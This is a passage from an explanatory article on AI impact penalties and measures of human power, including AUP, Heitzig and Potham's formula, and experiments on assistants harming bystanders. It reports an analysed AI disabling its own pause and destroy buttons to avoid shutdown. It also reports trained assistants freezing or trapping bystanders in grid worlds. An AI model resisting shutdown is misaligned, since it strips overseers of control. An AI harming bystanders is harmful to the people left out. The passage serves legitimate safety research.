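Between people, however, Heitzig and Potham designed the formula to give less weight to those with more power, and they want that weight to approach zero for very powerful people. Suppose ξ = 1 and two people each have a million options. If one of them loses half, P falls by 0.58 bits. If the other person had only one option, the same loss would lower P by about a millionth of a bit. An AI would therefore have almost no reason to avoid damaging a powerful person's prospects as long as someone else was powerless.

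### People who can have anything repaired

Measuring people's prospects avoids saturation only while those prospects are limited. Suppose the person with ten possible outcomes gets an AI that will bring about any of a million outcomes on request. If the AI makes half of those outcomes impossible, the person's attainable utility on randomly scored goals falls by only a millionth. The ceiling bound now applies to the person, because the AI's abilities count toward what the person can attain.

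Counting goals in bits fixes this case, but not the case of quick repair. Suppose a person can attain any of a million goals at once, and the AI then puts all but one out of reach until it repairs the damage. With γₕ = 0.99 and ζ = 2, the immediate loss of power is as follows.

| Time the AI takes to repair the damage | Power the person loses |
|---|---|
| 1 step | 0.03 bits |
| 10 steps | 0.3 bits |
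| 100 steps | 2.9 bits |
| It never does | 19.9 bits |

This is still an improvement on AUP, because Heitzig and Potham calculate capability from how the AI will actually behave. They therefore count in full any damage that the AI could repair but won't.

The calculation assumes that the AI will still be there. If it breaks down after destroying things that people relied on, they lose much more than calculated. Heitzig and Potham suggest making the AI assume a small chance at every step that it will stop working or turn against people. Suppose a person can achieve a million outcomes with the AI and ten without it, and an action would destroy half of either set. If there is a one in ten chance that the AI will be gone, the expected loss in attainable utility is about 0.0076, more than 7,000 times the loss if the AI were certain to remain.

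Designers could go further and measure only what people could do if the AI did nothing from then on. The measure would then register damage to people's own tools and skills, no matter how fast the AI could repair it. But the AI would get credit only for lasting help, such as building a bridge or teaching someone to read, and not for services it had to keep providing.

Dependence also gives the AI a reason to resist being switched off. Heitzig and Potham analyse an AI that can disable its own pause and destroy buttons. It will usually disable the destroy button, because its destruction would permanently reduce people's power. In one example, people have 100 bits of power with the AI's help and 90 without it. The AI then disables the pause button too if it expects the chance of people pausing it, each time they can, to be above roughly 1 in 11. By their approximation, this threshold falls as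 the AI's help becomes more valuable, to about 1 in 50 if that help adds 50 bits.

### When help counts as impact

Rohin Shah raised a different problem in his 2018 comments on Turner's first AUP design. He wrote that an AI penalized for changing what people can attain would never help them do anything. Suppose a treatment raises a patient's attainable utility from 0.5 to 0.9. AUP's formula would give this a penalty of 0.8, the same as for an injury that lowers it from 0.5 to 0.1.

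Turner again pointed to the effect of people's approval on the agent, but Shah thought this only partly helped. He argued that an AUP agent couldn't stop an asteroid that was about to wipe everyone out, even if it knew that people would want the asteroid stopped.

A simpler answer is to count only losses, as one variant in *Be Considerate* does. AUP counts gains because of concerns about the agent's own power, which do not apply directly when a patient recovers. Heitzig and Potham describe a similar rule for an AI that also has an ordinary task. The AI may take an action only if the expected long-term result for human power is at least as good as keeping that power at its present level forever. This rule allows the AI to help people, but sometimes no available action may satisfy it.

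Any rule based on total power also lets one person's gain make up for another's loss. With ξ = 1, if two people have two options each, no number of new options for the second can make up for taking one from the first. But with three such people, the AI could raise P by leaving one person with a single option and giving the other two five options each. Raising ξ protects each person against gains to larger groups. If everyone starts with two options, ξ would have to be about 33 to guarantee that no gain for the rest of the world's population could make up for one person losing their last choice.

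### Whose prospects, and which goals

A penalty on people's losses works only if the designers include the people who might be harmed. In *When Assisting One Disempowers Another*, Yang, Cakmak and colleagues (2025) measured the effect on someone left out. They trained assistants to help one user on 5-by-5 grids that also contained a bystander, and calculated how much influence the bystander's actions had over the next three steps. The table gives the share of grids on which the bystander had less influence than with an assistant that acted at random. Each row covers 100 grids.

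| What the assistant can do | Assistant maximizes the user's empowerment | Assistant infers the user's goal and helps with it |
|---|---|---|
| Push nearby boxes | 43% | 49% |
| Push and pull nearby boxes | 56% | 61% |
| Move any box | 31% | 58% |
| Move any box and freeze the bystander | 27% | 96% |

Some assistants stood on the bystander's goal square or left the bystander trapped in a corner. More capable assistants did not always do more harm. But when the goal-inferring assistant could freeze the bystander, it did so repeatedly, probably because it treated the bystander's movements as interference.

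Yang and colleagues then trained assistants to maximize the sum of the user's and the bystander's empowerment. In 106 grids where an assistant that considered only the user had harmed the bystander, this change increased the bystander's empowerment in 52% of them and made no significant difference in the rest. The user earned significantly less reward. The researchers knew of no objective way to decide how much weight to give each person, and the method requires the assistant to know what each bystander can do.

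These designs need information that AUP was meant to do without. Alizadeh Alamdari and colleagues suggest that designers could estimate other people's value functions by observation, simulation or crowdsourcing, but do not work out how to do this realistically. They also note that different people's rewards may be on very different scales. Heitzig and Potham avoid guessing what anyone wants, but their AI still needs a list of possible goals, a model of how people would pursue them, and a decision about who counts as a person.

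The list of goals can distort the result. If it divides one kind of goal into many small variations, that kind dominates the sum. Heitzig and Potham suggest avoiding an arbitrary list by treating every state of the world as a separate goal. But a board of 20 useless switches can then add as many as 20 bits to a person's power, while a free choice between ten careers adds only 3.3. The measure would have the same problem as in the seven-switch example, even though it is based on goals.

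*A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) defines the scale itself by what people value. It compares the outcome with two reference points: the value people would get if nobody deployed the agent, and the much lower value of a simple course of events that has nothing to do with what people want. Suppose these values are 100 and 5. Breaking a vase might lower the value from 100 to 99.9, about 0.1% of the way down, while a pandemic might lower it to 10, about 95% of the way. The normalizer is the distance between the reference points, which doesn't depend on the agent's abilities. But it does depend on people's true preferences, so it is more useful for analysing agents than as a penalty that an agent could calculate.

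In May 2026, Overman and Bayati published a method that keeps AUP's form but replaces attainable utilities with outside evaluators' scores of the agent's actions. It also drops the normalizer, because it tunes λ during use. The scores need not saturate as the agent improves, because an evaluator can judge the damage itself instead of what the agent could still achieve afterwards. If an evaluator scores doing nothing at 0.9 and wrecking a machine at 0.2, the difference is 0.7 however quickly the agent could rebuild the machine. The evaluator still has to recognise the damage, which may become harder as the agent's plans become more complicated. The penalty also uses absolute differences, so an action that the evaluators rate much better than doing nothing gets the same penalty as one they rate equally far below it.
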